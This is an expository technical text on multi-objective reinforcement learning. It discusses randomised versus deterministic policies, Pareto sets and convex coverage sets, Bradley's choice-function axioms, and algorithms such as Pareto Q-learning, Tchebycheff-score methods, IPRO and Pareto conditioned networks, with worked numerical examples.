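There are several reasons to forbid lotteries. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine. Two patients with identical records could receive different drugs, and their doctor could give no medical reason for the difference. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, make a similar point about manufacturing, where every unit of a product should have the same design. They also note that random choices make behaviour harder to reproduce, which complicates debugging. Randomised controllers are also harder to certify, because an inspector who watches one pass a test has seen only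 one of the things it might do. Deschamps and colleagues consider randomised policies ethically questionable or impossible to use where people need strong guarantees.

The debugging argument applies only to unrecorded randomness, because an engineer can replay a random run if the system records the seed of its random number generator. Hayes and colleagues also describe a dam controller that might, by chance, open all the gates and flood a nearby town. A controller that always opened them would be worse, so the example is an argument against judging any policy, random or not, only by an average that can hide a catastrophe. The equal treatment argument is harder to answer, because recording the seed does not justify treating the two patients differently.

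Forbidding lotteries can also leave no compromise. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that goes left or right once, and from the next step onwards incurs a cost on one objective or the other forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total costs are (9, 0) or (0, 9). Choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5), which is undominated and which no deterministic policy can achieve. A third direction with a total cost of (6, 6) would be in the same position as site C, because the coin toss would dominate it, but it would be the only compromise if lotteries were forbidden.

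### Time in place of chance

An agent that acts repeatedly can compromise without a lottery, as in White's example from 1982, where the three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). How well this works depends on the discount factor. Always taking the third action gives

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Alternating between the first two, starting with the first, gives

$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

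The second entry is smaller because the agent has to wait a step for that reward. It is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $3\gamma \ge 1+\gamma$, so alternating dominates the third action whenever $\gamma \ge 0.5$. At exactly 0.5, alternating gives (4, 2) and the third action gives (2, 2).

Other schedules dominate always taking the third action at lower discount factors. Taking the first action once and the second forever gives $(3,\ 3\gamma/(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma = 0.4$ this is (3, 2), while always taking the third action gives about (1.67, 1.67). This schedule dominates the third action for any $\gamma$ from 1/3 to 2/3. Below 1/3, no schedule does, because once the agent takes the first action, it can get at most $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on the second objective from then on, which is less than the $1/(1-\gamma)$ it would get by staying with the third action.

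In this example, supporters of the convex coverage set no longer need randomization, but they do need a high enough discount factor. Supporters of the Pareto set can still rule out randomization, but if they list only stationary policies, they will offer the user the third action and omit the schedule that dominates it.

A policy can also depend on what has happened so far. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company with two large clients. The company's utility is the smaller of the two clients' delivery totals. A deterministic policy that ignores the past always serves the same client, so its utility is 0. A policy that checks which client has received fewer deliveries can serve both in every run, whereas choosing one client at random at the start of each run would neglect the other.

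Such policies need memory, which is a drawback. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) recommends that controllers use strategies with little memory and little randomisation. Delgrange and colleagues warn that without randomisation, optimal policies may need arbitrarily large amounts of memory, which small devices do not have.

In one example, an agent tries to reach two goals, and each objective is the probability of reaching one of them. Deterministic policies without memory can achieve (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic policy that behaves differently after its first visit to a certain state achieves (1, 0.8), which no random choice among those three policies can match. Memory helps here because each goal counts only the first time the agent reaches it, so the right action depends on which goals it has already reached. With ordinary rewards that depend only on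 the current step, memory cannot improve on what randomised policies achieve on average.

If a device can't use policies with memory or randomness, the third action in White's example is undominated again. Whether a policy belongs to the Pareto set therefore depends on which policies we allow, so we need to decide which to allow before computing the set.

### Bradley's argument for maximality

The argument from increasing utility functions works because the score may not be a weighted sum. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley (2015) defends maximality even for scores that are weighted sums. Bradley discusses bets with uncertain probabilities, but the argument also applies to uncertain weights. It treats each admissible probability distribution as a committee member and asks which conditions a reasonable choice rule should meet.

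One condition is non-domination, which means we should reject an option if there is an alternative that every committee member thinks is at least as good and at least one thinks is better. Another is union consistency, which means that if steak is acceptable to choose from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, it should be acceptable when all three are available.

E-admissibility violates union consistency. Suppose we know nothing about a coin's bias, so the probability of heads $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. One bet wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, a second does the reverse, and a third option is not to bet. Not betting is acceptable against either bet alone, because it is at least as good as the first when $p \le 1/3$ and at least as good as the second when $p \ge 2/3$. But it is not the best of the three at any $p$, so E-admissibility rejects it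 when both bets are available, while maximality keeps it. The same is true of the mixed mining site C.

Bradley's slides for the paper list which conditions each rule violates. The table shows the conditions that matter for this comparison:

| Condition | What it requires | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | Reject an option if an alternative is at least as good for every member and better for some | Meets it | Fails, unless we remove dominated options first |
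| Union consistency | If an option is acceptable in each of two menus, accept it in the combined menu | Meets it | Fails |
| Mixing | Reject an option if it would be unacceptable with lotteries available | Fails | Meets it |
| All-or-nothing | If new options make one acceptable option unacceptable, they must do so to all of them | Fails | Fails |
| Convexity | If a lottery over acceptable options is available, accept it | Fails | Fails |

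Bradley does not count the last two against either rule, and dominated options are easy to remove. The disagreement is therefore about whether to give up union consistency or mixing.

The lottery reply relies on mixing, the axiom Seidenfeld and colleagues defend. A fair coin toss between the two bets has an expected payoff of £2.50 whatever $p$ is, which beats not betting. Bradley accepts that the two rules agree when every lottery is available, so both then reject not betting. But if no lottery is available, Bradley sees no reason why an option we do not have should affect our choice among those we do. This seems right. If the owner of the mine cannot draw lots, the fact that a lottery would beat C is not by itself a reason to reject C.

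A better objection, which needs no lottery and also counted against C, is that every committee member prefers one of the two bets to not betting. Not betting passes the two pairwise tests only because different members favor it in each, and none of them would choose it from all three options. The steak example is convincing because we imagine one diner with one ranking.

A defender of maximality can answer that we should reject an option only if we can say what to choose instead. The first bet is a bad replacement if the coin favours tails, and so is the second if it favours heads. How much this matters depends on when the uncertainty ends. If the company will know the market prices before it sends out its equipment, it has no use for C, because A or B will be more profitable at those prices. If it has to choose now, neither A nor B is clearly better than C, unless the owner is willing to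 assign probabilities to the prices.

Bradley also concedes that maximality keeps too much. Suppose one bet pays £1 if the next coin toss lands heads. Another pays 1p for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is better only if the probability of heads, $p$, is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999, but maximality and E-admissibility both keep it. Bradley therefore treats maximality as necessary but not sufficient for a good choice.

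### Too many candidates

Hayes and colleagues object that the Pareto set is typically too large, can take a prohibitive amount of computation to find, and may include many policies that the user would never want.

Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, show that discounting alone can make the Pareto front grow as fast as it did with the ten mining sites visited in turn. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at each of 20 steps. Without discounting, only the number of times it chooses each reward matters, so the 1,048,576 possible sequences have just 21 different value vectors. With a discount factor of 0.5, every sequence has a different value vector and none dominates another, so the Pareto front has 1,048,576 points. If the task never ends, the front has infinitely many points, because policies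 can depend on time, like those that replaced chance in White's example. As with the ten sites, a convex coverage set needs only two policies.

Mandow and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of objectives, the size of the Pareto front stays manageable if episodes have limited length, rewards are bounded integers, transitions are deterministic, and there is no discounting. If any of these conditions fails, the front can grow exponentially or become infinite.

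They also measured the growth on a grid where a submarine looks for treasure and tries to use as few moves as possible. When the submarine always moves as intended, a grid with six columns has six undominated value vectors. When it drifts in the wrong direction 20% of the time, there are 34,243. Larger grids exceeded a time limit of 96 hours. Rounding the values during the calculation makes the sets much smaller:

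| Columns in the grid | Exact front | Rounded to 0.02 | Rounded to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 56 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 34,243 | 143 | 36 |
| 10 | not finished | 491 | 108 |

Rounding loses little. A common measure of a front's quality is its hypervolume, the area it dominates above a fixed reference point. For six columns, the hypervolume is 252.6 for the exact front, 252.6 when rounding to 0.02, and 253.0 when rounding to 0.1. The last figure can exceed the exact one because rounding can increase values.

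Forbidding lotteries makes the computation harder in another way. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy achieves a given pair of values is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Suppose chance sends an agent to one of three rooms with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, and in each room the agent must choose one of two goals. To reach each goal exactly half the time without randomizing, the agent would have to split the numbers 3, 5 and 6 into two groups that each add up to 7, which is impossible. With many rooms, nobody knows a method that finds such splits quickly in every case. If the agent can toss a fair coin in each room, the problem is trivial, because the coin makes it reach each goal half the time.

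Approximation can shrink the Pareto set without assuming that utility is a weighted sum. An $\varepsilon$-approximate front contains, for every available policy, one that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. Roijers and colleagues credit this idea to work by Chatterjee and others and by Brázdil and others. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 tonnes, a site worth (6, 6) can replace one worth (6.001, 0), which Pareto dominance would keep. This assumes that small losses matter little. If a client cancels a contract on receiving less than 3 tonnes, replacing a site that yields 3 tonnes with one that yields 2.99 would lose the contract.

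The user does not have to read through the whole Pareto set to choose a policy. Hayes and colleagues describe work by Luisa Zintgraf and others in which the user compares a few policies and a program builds a model of the user's utility function from those comparisons. The program uses the fact that more of each objective is better, so the utility function doesn't need to be a weighted sum.

If the objectives are benefits to different people, we can also assume that the user prefers a fair distribution. Lorenz dominance expresses this by sorting the entries of each value vector from smallest to largest and comparing their running totals. For the mining sites, A and B both become (0, 10). The richer mixed site at (6, 6) becomes (6, 12), which is higher on both totals, so it Lorenz-dominates A and B. But C = (4, 4) becomes (4, 8), which is higher on the first total and lower on the second,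 so A, B and C all remain if these are the only three sites. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, acknowledge this limitation with a similar example, in which (8, 0) remains alongside (3, 4).

They also let the user choose how strong the fairness assumption is, using a number $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. One vector $\lambda$-Lorenz-dominates another if it is ahead, in the Pareto sense, after both are replaced by

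$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{v})$$

Here $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ is the sorted vector and $L(\mathbf{v})$ is the vector of its running totals. At $\lambda = 0$ this is Lorenz dominance. At $\lambda = 1$ the only assumption is that who gets which amount doesn't matter, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because its sorted form, (2, 4), is larger in both entries. Raising $\lambda$ can only add candidates, and all of them belong to the Pareto set.

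Michailidis and colleagues tested this on planning a transport line in the Chinese city of Xi'an, with between two and ten groups of residents defined by local house prices. A neural network trained to find the Pareto set returned fewer than ten policies for up to three groups, and more than sixty for ten groups. The basic version of their Lorenz method returned fewer than ten throughout. With more than seven groups, the hypervolume of the Pareto method's results fell sharply, while the Lorenz method still worked well. Assuming fairness can therefore produce better results even on a measure that does not reward fairness, because limited training is divided among fewer policies. But the assumption makes sense only if the objectives are interchangeable, as benefits to different groups of passengers might be, unlike a mine's profit and the pollution it avoids, where an even split would be meaningless.

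## Algorithms that compute the Pareto set

An algorithm for the convex coverage set can fix the weights and run an ordinary single-reward solver. This method never finds the mixed mining site C = (4, 4), because either A = (10, 0) or B = (0, 10) scores higher under every weighting. A nonlinear score can rank C highest, but ordinary solvers cannot maximise nonlinear scores. Algorithms for the Pareto set therefore either store sets of undominated vectors without using a score, or use a different kind of solver.

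### Nonlinear scores do not add up over time

Roijers and colleagues use the Tchebycheff score to illustrate the difficulty. This score penalises a policy for its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and, much more lightly, for the sum of its weighted shortfalls. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 3), each weight is 0.5, the lighter penalty is multiplied by 0.01, and there is no discounting. An agent that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) has a total of (3, 3), which scores 0. But each reward on its own is 3 short on one objective and scores −1.5 − 0.015 = −1.515, so the two scores add up to −3.03.

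A constant correction would not solve the problem. Suppose the ideal point is moved to (7, 7) and this agent is compared with one that earns (0, 3) twice. Each single reward scores −3.555, so the step-by-step scores add up to −7.11 for both agents. A solver that added up these scores could not distinguish the compromise, whose total of (3, 3) scores −2.04, from the extreme, whose total of (0, 6) scores −3.54.

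The Bellman backup relies on scores adding up over time. It picks the best continuation from each state without considering the rewards already earned, but under a nonlinear score the best continuation can depend on those rewards. For one nonlinear score, Peter Geibel added the rewards earned so far to the state in 2006. According to Roijers and colleagues, this method converges to the correct policy but learns slowly because there are many more states. They regard methods that put a nonlinear score directly into ordinary learning rules as heuristics, which may converge to a poor policy or not converge at all.

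### Backing up sets of undominated vectors

Addition, discounting and averaging preserve dominance, but they can change a ranking based on a nonlinear score. If one continuation dominates another, it still does after we add the same earlier rewards to both. An algorithm can therefore discard dominated continuations at every state without knowing which rewards the agent has already received.

D. J. White used this fact in a 1982 method that Roijers and colleagues describe. It stores a set of vectors $\mathcal{V}(s)$ for each state and repeatedly applies a set version of the Bellman backup:

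$$\mathcal{V}(s) \leftarrow \text{undominated}\bigcup_{a}\Big\{\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbf{v}_{s'} \;:\; \mathbf{v}_{s'} \in \mathcal{V}(s')\Big\}$$

The method combines the stored vectors of the possible next states as convex hull value iteration does, but discards only the dominated results.

White's one-state example, in which three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), is small enough to do by hand. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a starting value of (0, 0), the first two backups give:

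| Backup | First action earns (3, 0) | First action earns (0, 3) | First action earns (1, 1) | Vectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (4.5, 0), (3, 1.5), (3.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 3), (0, 4.5), (0.5, 3.5) | (2.5, 1), (1, 2.5), (1.5, 1.5), all dominated | 6 |

In the second backup, (3, 1.5) dominates (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), and (1.5, 3) dominates (1, 2.5), so the action that earns (1, 1) is useful only as the last step of a plan. Each further backup doubles the number of vectors, so there are 12 after the third and 192 after the seventh.

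White noted that an acceptable approximation need not take very many backups. This is true here because, after seven backups, all later rewards together are worth less than 1% of the most the agent can earn on either objective. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same accuracy takes 44 backups. Roijers and colleagues consider the method feasible only for small problems.

The stored vectors do not directly tell the agent what to do. Suppose the user picks (3, 1.5) from the second backup. The agent has to find how that vector arose, which was by earning (3, 0) first. It then subtracts this reward and divides by the discount factor:

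$$\frac{(3,\,1.5) - (3,\,0)}{0.5} = (0,\,3)$$

The remaining target is (0, 3), so the agent takes the action that earns it. The agent is in the same state at both steps but takes a different action because the target has changed, so tracking the target provides the memory that a non-stationary policy needs.

Some users want policies that always take the same action in the same state. For tasks without random transitions, Marco Wiering and Edwin de Jong published a version in 2007 that checks for this consistency during the backups. If a plan is inconsistent in only one state, the algorithm makes it take the current action on every visit to that state. If a plan is inconsistent in more than one state, the algorithm discards it.

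### Pareto Q-learning

White's method requires known rewards and transition probabilities. In 2013, Roijers and colleagues knew of no value-function method that could learn a Pareto set without them. In 2014, Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé published one called Pareto Q-learning. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it stores the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ and a set $\mathcal{N}(s,a)$ of undominated vectors for the rewards that follow.

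1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward and arrives in $s'$.
2. It updates the average $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ with the new reward.
3. It collects the vectors of all the actions available in $s'$, removes the dominated ones, and stores the rest as $\mathcal{N}(s,a)$.
4. Whenever it needs the vectors for $a$ in $s$, it calculates $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma\mathbf{v}$ for each $\mathbf{v}$ in $\mathcal{N}(s,a)$.

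Keeping the two records separate avoids having to match old vectors with new ones. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate slightly towards a new one, but when both estimates are sets of vectors, it is unclear which old vector corresponds to which new one.

Suppose the mining company's truck can leave its depot by two roads, and there is no discounting. The valley road leads to sites A, B and C. On the ridge road the truck first picks up (2, 2) from a roadside deposit, then reaches three sites worth (5, 0), (2, 3) and (1, 1). At the ridge, (2, 3) dominates (1, 1), so two vectors remain there. The backup at the depot gives:

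| Road | Reward on the way | Undominated vectors at the end | Totals at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | (0, 0) | (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) | (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) |
| Ridge | (2, 2) | (5, 0), (2, 3) | (7, 2), (4, 5) |

Since (4, 5) dominates (4, 4), the Pareto front at the depot is (10, 0), (7, 2), (4, 5) and (0, 10). Convex pruning would keep only (10, 0) and (0, 10), because at every weighting one of them scores higher than both of the other vectors.

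If the user picks (4, 5), the agent takes the ridge road, subtracts the (2, 2) it receives, and looks for (2, 3) among the ridge sites. If the user picks (7, 2), it takes the same road but looks for (5, 0). While the agent is still learning, its estimates may have changed since the user chose, so it may have to follow the closest vector instead of an exact match.

This simple form of tracking works when each action always leads to the same next state. Suppose a landslide diverts the truck to the valley half the time, after it has passed the roadside deposit. One good plan is to dig at (5, 0) if the truck reaches the ridge and at B if it ends up in the valley. On average, this plan is worth

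$$(2,2) + \tfrac12(5,0) + \tfrac12(0,10) = (4.5,\,7)$$

Subtracting (2, 2) leaves (2.5, 5), which no site in either place offers. The agent has to remember that (2.5, 5) combines (5, 0) in one place with (0, 10) in the other. An algorithm for random environments therefore has to store these combinations, and their number multiplies with every possible next state.

Pareto Q-learning also needs a table of all the states. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) describes it as limited to tasks with few, discrete states.

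### Tchebycheff scores

Other algorithms avoid storing large sets by looking for one undominated policy at a time. They maximise a Tchebycheff score, change its settings, and repeat. With an ideal point of (10, 10), equal weights and a light penalty of 0.01, the three original mining sites score as follows:

| Site | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Largest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 0 and 5 | 5 | −5.05 |
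| B = (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 | −5.05 |
| C = (4, 4) | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 | −3.06 |

C scores highest because it is never more than 6 tonnes short of the ideal. Maximising a weighted sum was like sliding a ruler across the earlier drawing. Maximising this score is like sliding the corner of a sheet of paper away from the ideal point, along the diagonal, until an edge or the corner touches a policy. Unlike the ruler, the corner can reach into the dent between A and B.

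A higher weight on an objective makes a shortfall on it count for more, so the favoured policy moves closer to the ideal on that objective. The weights do not set a fixed rate for trading one objective against another. Policy C is best when the first weight is between about 0.375 and 0.625, and A or B is best outside that range.

Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable weights can select any undominated policy even without the light penalty, whether or not policies may randomise. Some weights can then produce ties with dominated policies, but they show that some set of weights selects only undominated policies and still reaches every value vector on the front.

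They also compare the weighted-sum and Tchebycheff scores when policies may randomise. Suppose two actions earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Under a weighted sum, all lotteries between them tie at equal weights, and one of the two actions scores highest at any other weights. A user who wants (0.6, 0.4) therefore cannot choose weights that select only that lottery. With an ideal point of (0.8, 0.8), Tchebycheff weights of 2/3 and 1/3 do select it, because its shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.4 are equal after weighting.

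### The easier case: randomised policies

If policies may randomise and the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, finding the best Tchebycheff score is not hard. The value vector is a linear function of the occupancy measure, the record of how much discounted time a policy spends on each action in each state. An algorithm can therefore look for the occupancy measure with the smallest $z$ such that

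$$w_i\,(p_i - V_i) \le z \quad \text{for every objective } i$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is the ideal point. This is a linear program, and adding the light penalty keeps it linear. Patrice Perny and Paul Weng proposed a method of this kind in 2010. In 2006, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Thomas Henzinger had already used linear programming to approximate the whole front of randomised policies. For a fixed number of objectives and a given accuracy, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

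Qiu and colleagues handle the case where the agent has to learn the rewards and transitions. Their algorithm is like a game in which one player shifts weight towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, and the agent improves the resulting weighted sum. Halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. In another version, the agent explores only once and can then compute a policy for any weights the user names.

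On the mining problem, this game would alternate between A and B, because one of them is best under any weighted sum. It would output a fair lottery between A and B, worth (5, 5), whose largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, compared with 3 for C. The algorithm would therefore not return C, even though the proof that Tchebycheff scores reach every policy applies to C. Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

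Kubo and colleagues also work with randomised stationary policies, but replace the largest shortfall with a smooth approximation:

$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(p_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

The smaller $\tau$ is, the closer this comes to the original score. Because it is smooth, the algorithm can use its slope at the current policy as temporary weights for the objectives. At A, with equal weights, an ideal point of (10, 10) and $\tau = 1$, about 99% of the temporary weight goes to the second mineral. The algorithm improves the policy for these temporary weights, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy, and then recalculates the weights.

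Kubo and colleagues prove that each list of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, that this vector is undominated, and that every undominated vector is best for some list of positive weights. Small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the vector, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. With a weighted sum, by contrast, the choice jumps from A to B at equal weights. The algorithm's error after $k$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $k$. These guarantees are for tasks with finitely many states. They also built a neural-network version but did not analyze it theoretically.

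A weaker guarantee can cover policies with adjustable parameters. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use Tchebycheff weights to steer the training of a randomised stationary policy. They prove that it approaches a "Pareto-stationary" policy, meaning that no small change to the parameters would improve every objective at once. Halving the error takes about four times as much data. Every undominated policy is Pareto-stationary, but so are some bad ones. For example, a policy that almost always picks a worthless site can be very close to Pareto-stationary, because small changes to its parameters barely affect its choices. Hairi and colleagues settle for Pareto-stationarity because finding even a weakly undominated policy, one that no alternative beats on every objective, is NP-hard when the objectives are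 not convex functions of the parameters.

All these methods can find compromises, but if policies may randomise, lotteries over a convex coverage set already provide the same front. The Tchebycheff methods have the advantage of letting the user ask for one compromise directly, but they don't help a user who needs C and cannot accept a lottery.

### Searching for deterministic policies one region at a time

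Finding a deterministic policy that beats a given value vector on every objective is NP-hard, even if policies can use memory, according to a result by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger cited in *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025). The earlier problem with three rooms suggests why memory does not help. Chance sends the agent to only one room, so the agent has nothing useful to remember, and the difficulty is deciding in advance which goal to pursue in each room.

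Röpke and colleagues separate this question from the rest of the search. Their algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, assumes that some solver can answer it, and decides which questions to ask. It starts by drawing a box that must contain the whole front. Maximising each objective on its own gives the upper corner, and minimising each on its own gives the lower corner. It then repeats two steps:

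1. Pick the lower corner of an unexplored region and ask the solver for an undominated policy that beats this point on every objective.
2. If the solver finds one, remove everything it dominates and everything that would dominate it, then divide what remains. If the solver finds none, close the region.

The table below shows a full run for A, B and the two better mixed sites from earlier, at (6, 6) and (7.5, 3). The solver searches for the best Tchebycheff score, and the box runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10). The last column shows how far, on any objective, an undiscovered policy could still be from the nearest policy found.

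| Question | Must beat | Solver's answer | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A and B | 10 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (6, 6) | 4 |
| 2 | (6, 0) | (7.5, 3) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 6) | none | 2.5 |
| 4 | (7.5, 0) | none | 1.5 |
| 5 | (6, 3) | none | 0 |

The second question finds (7.5, 3), which optimistic linear support would miss.

Röpke and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between the solutions found and the true Pareto front never grows, and that the search ends once this gap is within a tolerance set by the user. If the front spans 10 units on each objective and the tolerance is 1, the search needs at most 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five, so the guarantee is mainly useful with few objectives. With a tolerance of zero, the search approaches the exact front but may never finish.

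A solver for these questions can treat the point to beat as a set of minimum requirements and maximise the sum of the objectives, instead of using a Tchebycheff score. The result is undominated, because any policy that dominated it would also meet the requirements and have a higher sum. For example, if the original mining company requires at least 1 tonne of each mineral, only C qualifies, even though A and B have higher totals.

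In *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) explains why each answer also has to improve on the given point by some minimum amount. The algorithm builds these points from policies it has already found, so without a minimum, the solver could keep returning the same policy. But if the minimum is too large, the search can miss policies that are only slightly better.

The proofs assume that the solver never makes a mistake. For deterministic policies with memory, Röpke and colleagues use neural networks that receive the rewards earned so far as an extra input. These networks are not guaranteed to be correct, so the reported gap is only an estimate. Suppose the network misses (7.5, 3) in the second question. The algorithm closes that region, and after the third question it reports a possible gap of 0, although the missing policy is 3 away from the nearest one found. The algorithm can correct a mistake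 if a later answer contradicts it, but here there would be no later question.

### Asking a network for a return

Reymond and colleagues introduced Pareto conditioned networks, which replace this search with supervised learning. The network takes the current state, the total reward the user wants and the number of steps left, and outputs an action. It learns from the agent's own past episodes, since the actions in each episode are an example of how to get the total reward that episode produced.

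Suppose the truck once took the ridge road and dug at the site worth (2, 3). This episode provides two training examples:

| Place | Total still to earn | Steps left | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | (4, 5) | 2 | Take the ridge road |
| Ridge | (2, 3) | 1 | Dig at the site worth (2, 3) |

The first episodes are random. After training the network on them, the algorithm picks an undominated total from its records, raises it slightly on one objective, and gives the network the result as a new target. The network wasn't trained on this target, but if it generalises well, the agent may get a better total than before. The algorithm adds the new episode to its records and continues training. Since memory is limited, it discards episodes whose totals are far from the current front or very close to others, so that the records keep covering different compromises between the objectives.

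After each action, the agent subtracts its reward from the target and reduces the number of steps left by one. Pareto Q-learning does the same tracking with a table instead of a network. One network can work for every compromise, and Reymond and colleagues tested the method with up to nine objectives. The method doesn't favour weighted sums, so it can find policies like C.

There is no proof that the method finds the whole front, even in a deterministic environment, because it can only learn from totals that the agent happens to reach. But in such an environment, a user who picks a recorded total can always get it, if necessary by repeating that episode's actions from the same starting state.

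Röpke and colleagues note that Pareto conditioned networks were designed for deterministic environments. In a random environment, the return from one episode can differ from a plan's average return. With the landslide, the plan that averages (4.5, 7) earns either (7, 2) or (2, 12) in each episode. The records never contain (4.5, 7), so the user never sees it as an option.

Luck causes a worse problem. Suppose the mining company also has a risky site that yields (12, 12) one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its average is (1.2, 1.2), which C dominates. But after one lucky episode, the records contain a total of (12, 12), which dominates A, B and C. If the user asks for that total, the network chooses the risky site, because no other action has produced it. Running each policy many times and comparing the averages would expose the mistake, but it would not recover good plans such as the one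 worth (4.5, 7), whose average never appears as a training target.

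## Do weighted sums find the compromise policies in practice?

Searching for the whole Pareto set is worth the extra work only if weighted sums miss policies that somebody wants. In theory, weighted sums miss no undominated policy if policies may randomise, because each one is optimal for some weighting. Yet in experiments, weighted sums repeatedly leave gaps in the Pareto front. Both can be true because a policy can be optimal for some weighting even though a learning algorithm almost never returns it.

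### Ties along an edge

In the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, two straight edges join the deterministic policies at (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). Each corner is optimal over a range of weights, but a point inside an edge is optimal only when the weight $w$ on the first objective is exactly 1/6 for the shorter edge or 1/2 for the longer one. If we draw $w$ at random, maximizing the weighted sum will almost certainly give a corner.

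Suppose a user wants (9.5, 5), halfway along the longer edge. At $w = 0.5$ it scores 7.25, but so does every other point on the edge. At $w = 0.49$ it scores 7.205, lower than the 7.265 for (6.5, 8), and at $w = 0.51$ it scores lower than (12.5, 2). So the user has to choose $w = 0.5$ exactly, and even then the solver may return any point on the edge. To be sure of getting (9.5, 5), the solver would have to find all the tied solutions, which Qiu and colleagues describe as computationally difficult.

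Standard learners make this worse. Q-learning, for example, takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, so when two actions tie, it picks one and produces a policy at a corner. Even a perfectly accurate learner would therefore find no policies along the edges.

Weighted sums do have one advantage during training. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in both states, which gives it (8.25, 5.25). This is dominated, for instance by (9, 5.5), but Lu and colleagues show that changing the policy in only one state cannot improve both objectives. A learner that changes one state at a time and accepts only changes that improve both would stop there, whereas one that maximises the equally weighted sum would continue, because always taking action $a$ in state Y raises the first objective by 1.25 and lowers the second by only 0.25.

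### A bonus for randomising

Lu and colleagues remove the ties by paying the agent to randomise. They add the same bonus to every objective at every step:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \alpha\, f\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\,(1, \dots, 1)$$

Here $f$ is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, so a blend of two different sets of probabilities always earns a larger bonus than the average of their separate bonuses. The chosen $f$ is entropy, which is zero for a deterministic choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

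At $w = 0.5$, both actions in state X earn a weighted reward of 3. Tossing a fair coin between them also earns 3, plus a bonus of about $0.69\alpha$, so the coin toss is now the only best choice. At other weights, the best probability of taking $a$ in X is

$$\pi(a \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4-8w)/\alpha}}$$

where $4-8w$ is how much more $a$ earns than $b$ under those weights. The formula for Y is the same with $6w-1$ in place of $4-8w$. It is this simple only because actions in this example do not affect the next state. The table gives the resulting value vectors, leaving out the bonus itself:

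| Weight on the first objective | No bonus | α = 0.05 | α = 0.5 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (6.5, 8.0) | (6.5, 8.0) | (7.4, 7.0) | (8.2, 5.5) |
| 0.45 | (6.5, 8.0) | (6.5, 8.0) | (8.3, 6.2) | (8.3, 5.3) |
| 0.5 | anything on the edge | (9.5, 5.0) | (9.5, 5.0) | (8.5, 5.2) |
| 0.55 | (12.5, 2.0) | (12.5, 2.0) | (10.6, 3.9) | (8.7, 5.1) |
| 1 | (12.5, 2.0) | (12.5, 2.0) | (12.5, 2.0) | (10.0, 4.0) |

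With $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy moves smoothly along the edge as the weight changes. With $\alpha = 0.05$, there are no exact ties, but nearly all the movement happens between weights of 0.47 and 0.53, so a user could easily miss that range.

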